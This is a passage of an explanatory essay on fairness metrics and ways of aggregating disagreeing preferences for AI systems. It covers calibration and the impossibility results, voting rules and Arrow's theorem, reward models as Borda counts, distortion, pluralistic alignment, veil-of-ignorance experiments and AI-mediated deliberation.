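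Calibration also has critics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher Lily Hu objects that everyone belongs to many groups. A score can be calibrated for Black and white defendants but still mean different things for younger and older ones, and only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every possible group. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, adds that people don't usually think a lack of calibration makes ordinary hiring unfairly biased, and doubts that algorithms should be judged differently.

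### Settling for approximate fairness

A practitioner may not need the metrics to be exactly equal. In *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023), Bell, Bynum and colleagues counted the combinations of error rates and predictive values, in whole percentages, consistent with Chouldechova's formula. Across all pairs of base rates, the number rose from 3,640 when the metrics had to match exactly to 199,314 when they could differ by up to ten percentage points. At a five-point tolerance, many combinations remained even for base rates almost 20 points apart.

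They then looked at 16 prediction tasks in five real datasets. For a Ukrainian maths exam, where the base rates of rural and urban students differed by 12 points, near-equality on all three metrics was possible for most sizes of the selected group. For the German exam, where the gap was 18 points, it was never possible. Near-equality also failed in one comparison of male and female students with a gap of only 6 points, where the outcome was rare in both groups. These results are a little optimistic because the researchers used the true outcomes to search for a suitable set of people, and a model might not be able to find such a set from the information available beforehand.

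Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved that even approximate fairness requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. How nearly equal or perfect depends on how large a difference between groups is allowed. In the court example, letting predictive values and false negative rates each differ by five points would shrink the gap in false positive rates from 15 points to about 10. A program with predictive values of 90% and 85% and false negative rates of 25% and 20% could bring the false positive gap below five points too.

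Greater accuracy helps in general, as Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, show. They consider scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole, though perhaps not within each group. For a yes-or-no outcome, they prove that:

miscalibration between groups + imbalance in scores = mean squared error × difference in group share

Both terms on the left are weighted averages. The mean squared error is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. The difference in group share is one group's share of the people with the outcome minus its share of the people without it. In the court example, group A makes up 71% of reoffenders and 38% of everyone else, a difference of 0.33. Halving the error would halve the total on the left. An adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged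 can only exchange one kind of unfairness for another, and an adjustment that reduces accuracy increases the total. Elzayn and Goldin found this pattern when they applied several standard fairness methods to the COMPAS data.

The total can be misleading, because unfairness against a group in one place can cancel unfairness in its favour elsewhere. The impossibility also does not always hold for outcomes that come in degrees, such as the number of days a liver patient survives. Elzayn and Goldin construct an imperfect score for such an outcome that is both calibrated and balanced, even though the groups' average outcomes differ. Their example is artificial, and they also give conditions under which the impossibility still holds.

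### Changing what follows from a prediction

How much a false positive matters depends on what happens to the person flagged. If the court sends flagged defendants to jail, the 100 people wrongly flagged in group A have a serious complaint. If it offers them job training instead, they have much less to complain about, and the 100 reoffenders the program did not flag may lose out.

Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, argues that reformers should reduce both the social inequalities that make base rates differ and the harm that a bad score does. Green thinks the impossibility seems inescapable mainly because researchers study a single decision in isolation. The theorem still holds after such reforms, but the conflict between fairness definitions does less harm. However, a court usually can't reform schools or policing, and it has to decide about today's defendants in the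 meantime.

Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, give a formal version in which people respond to incentives. For example, a tax office that flags suspected evaders could first equalise the error rates between two groups, partly by changing some labels at random. It could then adjust the fine for each group until both evade tax at the same rate. With equal base rates, predictive values can be equal too, but the same label may carry a bigger fine in one group. Some countries already scale fines to income, but a fine that depended on race would be much harder to defend. Penn and Patty also identify a broad range of cases in which the fines could be equal too. This approach doesn't help where people can't change the outcome by choice, as with survival after a transplant.

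### Fairness as an essentially contested concept

Jacobs and Wallach call fairness "essentially contested", and so does *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a handbook chapter. The philosopher W. B. Gallie introduced the term in 1956 for concepts such as art and democracy, whose proper use people dispute without end but with good arguments on several sides. Gallie set seven conditions, and fairness meets some of them better than others:

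| Gallie's condition | Does fairness meet it? |
|---|---|
| The concept credits something with a valued achievement | Yes. Calling a decision fair is praise. |
| The achievement has several parts | Yes. Accuracy, error rates and shares of a benefit can all matter. |
| People can rank the parts differently | Yes. ProPublica and Northpointe did. |
| The concept is open to revision as circumstances change | Yes. Legal standards of discrimination, for example, have changed. |
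| Each side knows that others dispute its use, and defends its own | Partly. Many writers talk past one another. |
| All sides accept the authority of an original exemplar | Doubtful. They share a maxim about like cases, but no model of a fair decision. |
| Continued competition may improve the achievement | Partly. The COMPAS dispute led to clearer definitions but no agreement. |

The fifth condition matters because some disputes about fairness may only be about what the word means. *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) examines how computer scientists, lawyers, social scientists and philosophers use the word differently. For example, a lawyer who uses it to mean a fair hearing may not disagree with a statistician who uses it to mean equal error rates.

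Gallie's account also has problems. Ernest Gellner objected that the exemplar seems to bring back an uncontested concept behind the contested one. If everyone accepted the same model of fairness, they could presumably settle disputes by looking at it more closely. Without an exemplar, it is hard to say why the two sides are arguing about one concept. A long dispute also does not show that nobody is right. People may have argued about error rates for sixty years because the question is difficult, and Hedden may have answered it correctly.

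Rawls's distinction between a concept and its conceptions can explain most of the COMPAS dispute without requiring an exemplar or an endless dispute. Under a test from Jacobs and Wallach, people who share a conception of fairness but disagree about how to measure it have a dispute about measurement, while people with different conceptions are disagreeing about values, even if they express the disagreement in formulas.

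### Choosing a metric

Matsui Smola and Smola prove that no finite checklist of metrics can guarantee fairness in their sense, so a court that satisfies as many metrics as it can, to avoid choosing among them, may still be unfair by that definition. Each item on the checklist compares the two groups' averages of some quantity, and if the groups' data differ at all, the averages of some quantity not on the list will differ. But their definition treats every difference in the data as possible unfairness. Whether a particular difference matters, such as one group living further from the courthouse, is a moral question.

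Another approach is to match the metric to the use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false positive rates for detention, equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, and calibration for a clinical score that a doctor reads against one threshold. This advice is sensible, but it already gives some stakeholders priority. Someone attacked by a released defendant might think that false negatives matter more in detention too. A court also can't simply leave the choice to the law, since some scholars argue that EU equality law, for one, cannot be automated.

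Statistics can show the consequences of each choice. In the court example, cutting group A's false positive rate to 5% while keeping the predictive value the same would spare 75 people a wrongful flag but leave 300 more reoffenders unflagged. Chouldechova cites estimates that a false negative does between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much harm as a false positive. On any of those estimates, the change would do more harm than good.

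Someone could accept all these figures and still favour the change, because they think it is wrong for innocent people in group A to face four times the risk of those in group B. Their complaint is about who bears the risk, so a larger total doesn't refute it. They and their opponents disagree about what the court owes to defendants and to possible victims, and more data won't settle that. Jacobs and Wallach want people to debate such choices openly as questions of value, because the stakeholders most likely to be affected can hardly take part when experts conduct the debate in mathematics.

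## Resolving conflicts by voting and averaging

When stakeholders disagree about values, they can vote on what an AI system should do, or score each option and average the scores. Both are aggregation rules, which turn many people's preferences into one decision. Different rules can produce different decisions from the same preferences, so stakeholders who agree to vote also need to agree on how to count the votes.

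### Four ways to count the same votes

Suppose 100 stakeholders vote on how the hospital's program should rank patients for a liver. They choose from the same three goals as the British health service did: need (policy A), benefit (policy B) and utility (policy C). B is something of a compromise, because the days of life a patient gains depend both on how soon they would die without the liver and on how long they would live with it.

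| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | B | C |
| 35 | C | B | A |
| 25 | B | C | A |

Under plurality, the option with the most first choices wins. That is A, with 40, even though the other 60 voters put it last.

Instant runoff, which Alaska and Maine use for some elections, removes the option with the fewest first choices and transfers those votes to each voter's next choice. B goes out first, and all 25 of its supporters prefer C to A, so C wins by 60 to 40. Stairs (2024) warns in *What Counts as the Best Way to Count Votes?* that instant runoff can produce perverse results. C's win may be one of them, since most voters prefer B to C.

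The Borda count gives an option two points for every first choice and one for every second choice. B wins with 125 points, ahead of C with 95 and A with 80.

Borda's contemporary, the Marquis de Condorcet, proposed instead that an option should win if it would beat each of the others in a two-way majority vote. B beats A by 60 to 40 and C by 65 to 35, so B is the Condorcet winner.

The Borda and Condorcet methods agree here, but they don't always. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* describes an election with good arguments for two different winners, a dispute that goes back to Borda and Condorcet themselves.

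Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 23 people vote on three options, here called P, Q and R. P beats Q by 12 to 11, Q beats R by 13 to 10, and R beats P by 15 to 8, so whichever option wins, a majority prefers another. The Borda count elects R, instant runoff elects P, and a method that ignores the narrowest of the three majorities elects Q.

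### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that no voting rule can avoid every problem of this kind. He considered rules that take each person's ranking and produce a single ranking for the group. The group's ranking has to be complete and consistent, so if it puts P above Q and Q above R, it must put P above R. Arrow then set four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* explains:

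- **Unrestricted domain:** The rule can handle any coherent rankings that people submit.
- **Weak Pareto:** If everyone prefers one option to another, the group's ranking does too.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** How the group ranks two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- **Non-dictatorship:** There is no one person whose strict preferences the group's ranking always follows.

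Arrow proved that with three or more options and a finite number of voters, no rule that always produces a ranking meets all four conditions. Deciding each pair by majority, for example, meets the conditions but can produce a cycle instead of a ranking, as it does with P, Q and R.

The theorem does not show that fair voting is impossible or that every election goes wrong. With only two options, majority rule meets all the conditions. Majorities also never form a cycle if everyone's preferences fit along a line, as they do in the liver vote, where B lies between A and C and nobody puts it last. The theorem also covers only rules that use rankings, so it doesn't apply if people rate the options and the ratings can be compared between people.

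Conitzer and colleagues conclude that a rule based on rankings must relax the independence condition to avoid dictators and vetoes. Relaxing it can be reasonable because third options can carry useful information. Someone who ranks eight other policies between A and C probably cares more about the choice between A and C than someone who ranks A and C next to each other.

### Pooled comparisons as an election

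Chatbot developers who pool human comparisons to train a reward model are using an aggregation rule, even if they never chose one, because people disagree about which answer is better and the model gives each answer a single score.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that under this process the reward model ranks answers in the same order as a Borda count, by how often each answer wins on average against the others. Their proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs of answers, and a model that can give any answer any score.

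Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, present a short proof. Training stops improving the scores when, for each answer:

average predicted win rate against other answers = average actual win rate against other answers

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, raising an answer's score always raises its predicted win rate. An answer with a higher actual average win rate must therefore get a higher score.

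Suppose someone asks a chatbot for feedback on a weak business plan. Answer X is blunt and answer Y is gentle. Answer Z is the same as Y with a pointless extra paragraph, so everyone prefers Y to Z. Of 100 people, 60 rank the answers X, Y, Z, and the other 40 rank them Y, Z, X. X beats each rival by 60 to 40, but Y wins the Borda count with 140 points to X's 120. A reward model trained equally on all three pairs would make these predictions:

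| Comparison | People who prefer the first answer | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| X against Y | 60% | 42% |
| X against Z | 60% | 78% |
| Y against Z | 100% | 82% |

Although every prediction is wrong, the averages are right. X, for example, wins 60% of its comparisons on average in both columns. Y averages 70%, so it gets the highest score, and further training will push the chatbot towards the gentle answer that most people like less.

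If the developers delete Z, the model learns only that 60% prefer X to Y, and X gets the higher score. Nobody has changed their mind about X and Y, so this breaks Arrow's independence condition. The problem is realistic because, as Halpern and colleagues point out, language models often produce many versions of the same answer. If the developers draw answers at random for comparison, Y scores highest in this example only when Z makes up more than a fifth of the draws.

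The Borda count can also reward people for misreporting their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. If 21 of the 60 people who like X best pretended to prefer Z to Y, X would win by 120 points to 119.

Another decision that looks technical can change the winner. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers keep only the majority's preference on each pair of answers and discard the rest as noise. Training on those majority preferences amounts to using a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many pairwise contests they win. X wins two contests, Y wins one and Z wins none, so X would come first.

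Electing Y is defensible because everyone ranks it first or second, whereas 40 people rank X last. The Borda count tends to favour answers that many people find acceptable, although critics complain that this rewards blandness. The rule is reasonable, but developers should know that they are using it.

### Choosing a rule deliberately

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should choose their rule openly, with help from social choice theory, the study of how groups make decisions. They think this would make AI systems fairer, more accurate on factual questions and more widely accepted. In one proposal, several people rank the same set of answers, an explicit voting rule combines the rankings, and the reward model trains on the result. Anyone could then inspect the rule or argue for a different one. They don't say which rule is best, but they suggest that resistance to near-copies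 of an option matters more for chatbots than for choosing a restaurant, where the options are rarely so similar.

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models against two requirements. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the model scores the preferred answer higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority preferences fit together into a ranking the model can produce, the model produces that ranking. In the business-plan example, the majority preferences form the ranking X, Y, Z, but standard training puts Y first.

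The Borda count always meets the first requirement. But Ge and colleagues proved that standard training can fail both requirements when the reward model is linear, meaning that it scores an answer by adding up weighted features. Their proof covers a fixed set of features, such as the internal representation a language model has already learned.

Surprisingly, a model can contradict a unanimous preference. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) helps explain this with a small example. Suppose a model scores answers on detail and accuracy, with a limit on the total weight it can use, and learns from one person who cares mostly about accuracy. The first answer is much more detailed than the second and equally accurate. The third is very slightly more accurate than the second and very slightly less detailed. The person prefers both the first and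 the third to the second. But the biggest differences in the data are in detail, so training puts nearly all the weight there, and the model ranks the second answer above the third. When a model learns from many people, their disagreements can limit the weights in a similar way.

More flexible models don't necessarily fix this. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that the failure can persist in polynomial models of any fixed degree and in some small neural networks. For linear models, it disappears in an idealised case where the comparisons cover every direction of difference evenly, which suggests developers might reduce the problem by choosing comparisons carefully.

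They acknowledge that large groups of people rarely agree unanimously, but they think the result matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles that some developers use to guide training, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A model could then give a higher score to an answer that is both less helpful and more toxic.

Ge and colleagues also designed a rule that meets both requirements. It fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it chooses the answer with the most majority wins among those the model's features allow there, and it never contradicts a unanimous preference. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents another method, based on linear programming, that meets these two requirements and two more. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical and that they weren't trying to outperform existing methods.

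### Maximal lotteries

When majorities form a cycle, any single winner is somewhat arbitrary. A maximal lottery instead picks the winner at random, with probabilities set so that no option would beat the lottery on average. For the 23 voters, it picks Q 64% of the time, P 27% and R 9%. Always choosing R, for instance, would only tie with the lottery on average, because R's wins against P exactly offset its losses to Q.

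A training method called Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to chatbots. It trains the chatbot against versions of itself until no rival version would give answers that people prefer on average. The method does this without reducing people's comparisons to one score per answer.

If there is a Condorcet winner, a maximal lottery always chooses it. So in the business-plan vote, X wins with or without Z, the pointless copy. But it also means the 40 people who want gentle feedback never get it. Maximal lotteries reflect disagreement when majorities conflict with each other, but they don't give a minority its share.

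### Distortion

A single comparison shows that someone prefers X to Y, but not how strongly. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much worse the results can be because this information is missing. It represents how good an answer is for a person as a number from 0 to 1, called utility. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that the method might achieve only half of the highest possible average utility.

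They assume that each person chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference in utility multiplied by a number β. The higher β is, the more reliably people choose the answer that is better for them. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

D = (β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

This holds for any number of people, as long as there are enough possible answers. Maximal lotteries achieve D exactly. The Borda count has a higher distortion than D when there are at least three answers, but never more than D². For large β, D is about β/2, while Borda's distortion is at least about β.

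| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 | D (best possible guarantee) | D² (upper limit for Borda) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The potential loss grows as people choose more reliably, because mistakes help show how strong people's preferences are. Someone who only slightly prefers X will sometimes pick Y by accident, so less decisive results are a sign of weaker preferences. This sign is missing when people never make mistakes.

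A simplified version of the case behind the limit sets β at 5. For 20% of people, one special answer is worth 1 and all the others are worth nothing. For the other 80%, the special answer is worth nothing and each of the others is worth 0.1. The special answer wins about half of its comparisons, because the 20% nearly always choose it and the 80% often choose it by mistake. The other answers also win about half of theirs, so no method can tell from these results which answer is special. Yet the special answer has an average utility of 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the others.

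When training chatbots, developers usually stop the model from drifting too far from its original behaviour. Gölz and colleagues proved that with this constraint, the distortion of ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback can grow exponentially with β, and for some ways of pairing the answers it has no upper limit. Nash learning still guarantees D.

These are worst cases, and real preferences may produce much less distortion. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, then measured the results against ratings they had held back. Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 for the group that fared worst. Their method, which can serve different groups different coffees, reduced this to 1.08. The worst-served group then got about 93% of what the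 best single policy for that group would have given it, up from about 78%. However, choosing coffee is a milder test than questions on which a minority has far more at stake than the majority.

### Pluralism and juries

Developers can also try to preserve disagreement instead of settling it. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, describes three kinds of pluralism that earlier researchers distinguished. In the business-plan example they would work like this:

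| Approach | What the chatbot does |
|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | Presents the range of reasonable answers, so the user sees both X and Y |
| Distributional pluralism | Matches the population, giving X 60% of the time and Y 40% |
| Steerable pluralism | Lets each user choose blunt or gentle feedback |

Steerable pluralism looks best here because everyone can get the answer they want. Under distributional pluralism, people would get their preferred answer 52% of the time on average, compared with 60% if the chatbot always gave X. The advantage of distributional pluralism is that people who prefer Y would get it 40% of the time instead of never.

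None of these approaches would help the hospital much, because each surgeon could choose a different ranking but only one patient can receive a given liver. Conitzer and colleagues likewise point out that a national government may need a single system for all its citizens. Chatbots can tailor their answers to each user, but Halpern and colleagues warn that this may reinforce the user's existing views.

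Jury learning keeps individual differences but reaches one decision. Developers model each person's preferences separately, then choose the jurors whose models will vote. Freedman treats each person's preferences as a different mixture of a few shared scoring functions, and cites evidence that about ten comparisons are enough to estimate a new person's mixture. The chatbot generates several answers, each juror's model ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Developers can add new jurors as values change.

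Freedman uses instant runoff because adding a near-copy of an answer doesn't change the outcome. But instant runoff can also eliminate a compromise that would have beaten either rival, as it did in the liver vote. Freedman tested the idea with simulated people and found that the make-up of the jury and the voting rule both had a large effect on the result. The test didn't measure whether a model would vote as a real juror would.

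A reward model can also record that people disagree without data on who they are. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. Their data mixed judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness without labeling which was which. They then tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. When the researchers judged each answer by the bottom of its range, the rate for one of the new models was only 13%, although its accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. When they used the average of the range instead, the same model's rate was 32%, worse than the standard model's, so the improvement came from treating disagreement as a reason for caution.

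### Prejudiced preferences

A voting rule counts a preference regardless of the reason for it. If most stakeholders want the hospital to rank immigrants last because they dislike them, every rule described so far will give that preference some weight, and most will adopt it.

One reply is to look at the reasons behind a vote as well as the vote itself. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that people could justify their rankings by citing principles from a fixed list. The system would learn how well each answer satisfies each principle and how people weigh the principles. Someone who wanted immigrants ranked last would have trouble finding a principle that supported it.

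This would help against open prejudice, but people could give a respectable reason that wasn't their real one. Someone also has to write the list, and people disagree about what counts as prejudice. Some people in the kidney interviews held patients' past conduct against them, which one stakeholder might see as bias and another as treating patients as they deserve. Conitzer and colleagues worry that someone could use corrections for psychological quirks in people's feedback to remove inconvenient opinions. Someone could likewise remove such opinions by labelling them prejudice. The objection therefore doesn't rule out voting, but it does show that a vote needs limits set outside the vote itself.

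### Intensity and rights

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to American universities. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for their studies. Training on users' comparisons of its answers teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less often. This saves most users a little time, but poorer students may never learn how they could afford to go.

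Developers can respond by collecting more information. Halpern and colleagues describe research showing that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons from each person are enough to work out how preferences vary across the population, but one is not. The time people take to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel. Alternatively, developers can ask people for ratings and average them.

Averaging, however, gives people a reason to exaggerate. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, two people rate an answer 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves a 3. The honest average is 5, but the third person can bring it down to 4, closer to their 3, by reporting 0. The median would stay at 6 either way. But the median resists exaggeration by ignoring how far the lowest rating is from the rest, so it also ignores sincere strong feelings. For the Pell Grants, an honest average would protect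 the poorer students and a median would not.

It also isn't obvious that the intensity of people's preferences should always count. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A result can also have a high average and still be unequal. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with an answer worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. Both average 2, but multiplying people's utilities instead of adding them favours the first, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

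Rights are harder to include in any such total. Many people think that immigrants have a right to equal consideration for a liver, and that ranking them last would be wrong no matter how much it pleased everyone else. The best response is to take that policy off the ballot, much as a constitution stops a legislature from passing certain laws. Stakeholders could still vote on whether to give priority to need or to benefit. This answers the objection as long as people can agree on which rights to protect.

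### Who votes, and on what

Before a vote, someone has to decide who can vote and what the options are. Conitzer and colleagues note that developers have often used online labour platforms such as Mechanical Turk to recruit the people who judge answers. Those workers may have little in common with the people a system affects. In the hospital's case, sick people whom no doctor has referred for a transplant would probably not get a vote. LaCroix argues that deciding whose interests count is a matter of governance, which better engineering can't settle.

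The result depends just as much on which options are offered. Stakeholders who can choose only between need, utility and benefit can't vote for a policy that gives extra weight to the young. In the business-plan example, whoever decided to include Z changed which plan won, without having to vote.

Defenders of voting can reply that every method of building AI involves these choices, and that social choice theory at least makes them explicit. Developers could draw a representative sample of the people affected, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or let stakeholders elect representatives. They could also involve stakeholders in building the models that vote on their behalf, as the WeBuildAI project did for food donations. Conitzer and colleagues also suggest letting people write the answer they want instead of choosing from a list.

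Developers could handle near-copies by giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others. Halpern and colleagues report that Procaccia and colleagues designed a method that does this and proved that adding a near-copy then barely changes the scores. But someone must first decide how to measure similarity. A blunt answer and a gentle one might count as near-copies if similarity depends only on the advice they contain.

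These improvements make it easier to see who has power over the result, but voting still can't establish its own authority. Before stakeholders could vote on who should have a vote, they would need to know who could take part in that vote. At some point they have to rely on an existing authority, such as a legislature, or persuade one another with reasons.

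## Resolving conflicts by deliberation and public justification

Suppose 80 of a hospital's 100 liver patients vote for a ranking that gives each of the 80 an extra year of life at the expense of the other 20. Those 20 may not consider being outnumbered a good enough reason to accept the result. Many philosophers think that a fair decision must be justifiable to each person it affects, however many people prefer it. Public justification is the search for reasons that everyone affected could accept. Deliberation is discussion in which people exchange reasons and may change their minds.

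### Agreement under fair conditions

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed an influential version of this idea, contractualism, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He argues that an act is wrong if it violates principles that no one could reasonably reject. To test a principle, you find the person with the strongest objection to it, then compare that objection with the strongest one any single person has to the alternatives. Many people's small objections can't combine to outweigh one person's large one. In Scanlon's example, equipment has fallen on a technician at a television station, and he is getting painful electric shocks. Freeing him would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks the station must free him even if millions are watching, because no single viewer would lose nearly as much as he would.

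Rawls proposed a different test, the veil of ignorance. People choose principles for their society without knowing what position they will have in it, or even what moral beliefs they hold, so they can't favour themselves. Rawls predicted that they would give priority to the worst-off. The economist John Harsanyi predicted that they would choose whatever produced the most benefit overall.

Rawls also pointed out that people can support the same principle for different reasons, which he called an overlapping consensus. For example, a religious donor family might oppose selling places on the liver waiting list because they believe every life is sacred, while a surgeon with no religion might oppose it because people would die as a result.

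*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) applies Rawls's ideas to AI. Gabriel argues that even if someone discovered the true moral theory, they couldn't convince everyone else of it, so building it into AI would mean imposing their values on others. Gabriel instead favors finding principles that people with different values could all regard as fair. Gabriel thinks people choosing principles behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own place in society, would probably want AI to be safe. They might also want human control over it and limits on the gap between those who gain from it and those who lose.

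Gabriel considers human rights the best candidate for a worldwide overlapping consensus, but sees a trade-off between support and guidance. Rights against harm have wide support but don't specify what designers should aim for, while rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support. Published AI principles have a similar weakness. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents that found growing agreement on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but large differences in how these principles were interpreted. Companies wrote the largest share of the documents, and few came from Africa or South America.

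### Three policies for one waiting list

These tests can favour different rankings. In this invented example with 100 patients and three policies, the figures are the average years of life each patient can expect.

| | Sickest first | Priority for the young | Most life-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 sickest patients | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 young adults | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| 80 other patients | 10 | 10 | 11 |
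| Total for all 100 | 870 | 920 | 940 |

In a vote, the 80 would probably choose the policy with the most life-years. Someone who reasoned like Harsanyi behind the veil would choose it too, because they could expect 9.4 years with an equal chance of being any patient. Someone who reasoned like Rawls would put the sickest first, since that policy leaves the worst-off with three years instead of two.

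Scanlon's test seems to favour giving priority to the young. Each young adult loses six years under either of the other policies, while nobody else loses more than one year if the young have priority. A contractualist could reply that a year matters more to someone who has only three, but for this reply to succeed, that year would have to matter more than six years do to someone who has only four.

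An overlapping consensus might not choose any of these policies. It could still rule out selling places on the list.

Rawls designed the veil of ignorance for a society's main institutions, not for a hospital's software. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* notes that scholars disagree about whether his principles apply to private companies. The harder problem is that people who agree that a ranking must be justifiable to everyone can still disagree about how to test whether it is, so a hospital that picks one test takes a side in that disagreement.

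### Choosing principles behind a veil

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five online studies of what people choose behind a veil of ignorance. The 2,508 participants were mostly UK residents. Each played a tree-harvesting game with an AI assistant and three other players, who were really bots. The players' fields differed in quality. Participants decided whether the assistant would help the worst-off players or maximize the total harvest by helping those with the best fields. Some knew which field they had when they decided, and others didn't.

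In the second study (890 participants), the veil multiplied the odds of choosing to help the worst-off by 2.6, which would raise a 50% chance of making that choice to 72%. The effect was significant in the first four studies, including one in which participants knew that the other players were bots.

The effect was not significant in the fifth study, where participants saw charts of the results and the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" instead of descriptions. Participants behind the veil still mentioned fairness more often than the others when explaining their choices. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that without a description in words, people may be less likely to do the kind of moral reasoning that changes their choices. Alternatively, a phrase like "most disadvantaged" may nudge people towards helping.

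After the game, the researchers gave each participant a new field and asked them to choose again. Some people who had chosen to help the worst-off would now do better by switching. Among these people in the second study, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. Among people who had chosen to collect the most trees and would now gain by switching, the figures were 29% and 33%, so the veil didn't make that choice more stable. The second round was hypothetical, and even in the real one the largest bonus for harvesting was £1.50, so someone who sticks to a principle in this game might not do so when their own transplant is at stake.

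People behind the veil seem to help the worst-off more out of fairness than out of caution in case they turn out to be the worst-off themselves. In the first study, mentions of fairness accounted for 51% of the variation in their choices, while attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%. However, participants explained their choices afterwards, so some may have been justifying what they had already done.

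Participants had only two principles to choose from, and many people might prefer a mixture. Weidinger and colleagues mention earlier experiments by Frohlich and colleagues in which people supported guaranteeing everyone a minimum and then maximising the total. The hospital could do the same by reserving some livers for the sickest and giving the rest to the patients who would gain the most years.

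Patients on the waiting list know how ill they are, so the hospital can't put them behind a real veil of ignorance. Healthy members of the public are closer to being behind one, because most don't know whether they will ever need a liver. Veil reasoning may also help the hospital explain its policy. According to *COVID-19 double jeopardy*, studies suggest that observers distrust people who defend hard medical choices on utilitarian grounds, but accept such choices more readily when they consider them from behind a veil.

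### AI-written group statements

Deliberation lets people hear from others instead of reasoning alone behind a veil of ignorance, but it is slow and expensive to organise. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a 2025 essay, describes how the United States redesigned its rules for allocating kidneys after consulting patients, doctors and the public. Doctors and patient groups praised the new formula, which weighs ten factors, but the process took 20 years.

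In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built and tested a faster method, the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. About five people privately write their opinions on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts group statements, a reward model predicts how each person would rank them, and a voting rule picks the best candidates. The participants rank these and criticise the winner, and the system then writes new versions for them to rank. The method still uses voting, but people vote on statements meant to express what they have in common.

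More than 5,700 people in the UK took part in the experiments. In one, a member of each of 75 groups acted as mediator and wrote a statement, as the AI did. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but they weren't professionals.

The discussions also increased agreement within groups. The majority's lead over the minority grew by about eight percentage points on average, and in one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. The lead didn't grow when participants only read and rated each other's opinions. However, in 60% of the discussions, participants reported no change in their view.

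People with minority opinions made up 29% of a divided group on average, and the AI's first statements gave their views a weight of 29%. After the critiques, that weight rose to 36%. But opinions still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

Tessler and colleagues also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the UK population. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit didn't change. The system doesn't check facts, so a group with false beliefs can get a false statement that everyone likes.

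These results are encouraging for finding common ground, but it is easier to endorse a statement than to accept an unfavorable decision. A patient might sincerely endorse "We should balance urgency with long-term survival" and still object to a ranking that puts them last. *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human relationships involved in deliberation. Users of the Habermas Machine never speak to each other, which protects them from social pressure but gives them little chance to build trust.

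*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* suggests that 1,000 people could use the method by forming 100 groups of ten. The system could then look for agreement between groups, and between groups of groups. Participants could inspect the statements at each stage. The essay warns that statements for very large groups could become bland, and that the reward model may misread people who don't write in standard English.

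### A constitution from the public

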